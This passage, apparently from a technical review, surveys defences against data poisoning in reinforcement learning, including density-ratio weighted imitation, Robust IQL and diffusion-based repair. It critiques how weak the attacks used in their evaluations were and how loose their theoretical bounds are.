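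Differential privacy might extend to online training, because an edited record can affect later data only through the agent's noisy parameters. Researchers have built private online learners for simple settings. To turn these learners' privacy guarantees into poisoning certificates for agents trained with algorithms like PPO, researchers would still have to keep the noise low enough for the agents to learn.

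### Weighting data by a trusted reference set

Other methods offer weaker guarantees but tolerate more corruption in experiments. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* assumes the developer has some trajectories known to be clean. It trains a classifier to distinguish these from the main dataset. It then trains a policy to imitate the main dataset, giving less weight to trajectories that look unlike the clean ones.

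If the classifier gives a trajectory a probability *d* of being from the clean set, its weight is *d* / (1 − *d*), limited to between 0.001 and 2. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.1 gives 0.11. The trusted set in the experiments was not especially small, at 20% of the expert trajectories.

With random sensor noise (5% of the normal spread), the weighted method kept a return of 6,000 to 6,500 on Walker2d at every level of corruption, while the return from ordinary imitation fell from 6,500 to 4,500. On two other robots, the weighted method did 3% to 7% worse than the best alternative when few trajectories were noisy.

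The result with 100% of trajectories corrupted is hard to explain. The main dataset had no clean trajectories left to receive higher weights, and the method isn't supposed to train the policy on the trusted set. The theory doesn't cover this case either. It claims that the error doesn't depend on the amount of corruption, but this requires the maximum weight to be at least 1 / (1 − α), where α is the corrupted share. A maximum weight of 2 meets this condition only when α is at most 50%.

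The noise was small but random, so it is a poor substitute for gradient alignment. A classifier can learn to recognise noise that looks the same in every trajectory. A trajectory in which the attacker had carefully edited a few states would be harder to detect, and the method would have to reduce the weight of the whole trajectory to remove them.

*dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) adds a hash check to confirm that nobody has altered the trusted set, a sensible step because poison in that set would mislead the classifier. But if the program finds no stored hash, it creates one from the current file, so it would approve a set that an attacker had already changed. The written procedure also aborts training when verification succeeds, which is presumably a mistake. Pandian and Kshetri don't report how well the combined defence performs, and they acknowledge that it could struggle with very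 finely designed attacks.

### Robust offline algorithms

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that IQL withstood most kinds of corruption better than other offline learners. They attribute this to the way it trains its policy, which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high advantages. Their improved version, Robust IQL, makes three changes:

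- It rescales all the readings in a state to a similar range.
- It limits the influence of large errors in the value estimates. Under an ordinary squared loss, an error of 10 pulls ten times as hard as an error of 1. Under the *Huber loss* that Robust IQL uses, with a threshold of 1, both pull equally hard.
- It trains several value networks and uses one of their lower estimates, which penalises records on which they disagree.

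The Huber loss works best against poison that causes large errors. The coordinated edit in the earlier Breakout example raised a learning target by only 0.44. With a threshold of 1, the loss does not reduce the effect of an error that small.

Yang and colleagues changed 30% of the transitions, moving each reading by up to one standard deviation. They made some edits at random and optimised others, using 100 gradient steps to find a nearby state in which a separate value network, trained on clean data, gave the recorded action the lowest possible value. The table gives the scores after edits to states, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play.

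| Task | Edits to states | Imitation | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 33.4 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 27.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Optimised | 34.5 | 5.0 | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| Walker2d | Random | 9.6 | 19.4 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Walker2d | Optimised | 12.7 | 61.8 | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Hopper | Random | 21.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Hopper | Optimised | 21.6 | 78.0 | 32.8 | 50.8 |

Robust IQL beat ordinary IQL in every row of the table, but the optimised edits did less harm than random ones in nine of the twelve comparisons. This suggests that the optimised attack was weak. It tried to make a recorded action look bad to a value network, whereas gradient alignment tries to find the edit that most misdirects training. Good scores against this attack are therefore weak evidence of how Robust IQL would cope with a stronger one.

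The method did much better against edits to next states, the part of the record that SWAAP changes. After optimised edits, ordinary IQL scored about 0 on Walker2d and 1 on Hopper, while Robust IQL scored 61 and 66. But Yang and colleagues tuned it separately for each task and type of corruption, and a real defender wouldn't know which type to expect.

They also prove a bound on the harm to IQL, but it is too loose to serve as a certificate. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can return more than 100. The bound's corruption term is 20,000 × √(*M*ζ/*N*), where ζ/*N* is the average corruption per record and *M*, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the data cover the policy's behaviour. That term falls below 100 only if the average corruption is under 0.000025 on the paper's scale.

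Later methods try to repair the data. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that several offline learners didn't fully recover even after every corrupted record was removed, especially when the dataset was small. The gaps break up sequences that the learners need. ADG instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to find the corrupted states and estimate their original values. Liu and colleagues report scores close to those on clean data.

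Small edits are hard for this approach to detect. According to ADG's analysis, the signal that separates corrupted records from clean ones falls with the square of the noise size, so reducing the noise from one standard deviation to a twentieth of one makes the signal 400 times weaker. The analysis also assumes random noise, while an attacker can choose edits that look natural to the model.

Most other successors use similar tests. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses the same two kinds of state edits as Yang and colleagues. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) adds random noise to 20,000 of 100,000 transitions. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) continues the corruption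 while the agent gathers new data, but its edits to observations are also random.

An edit of one standard deviation is as large as a reading's normal variation, so anyone who plotted the recordings would probably see it. None of these studies appears to have tested its defence against edits that are both very small and optimised to steer training, like those in the attack by Foley and colleagues.
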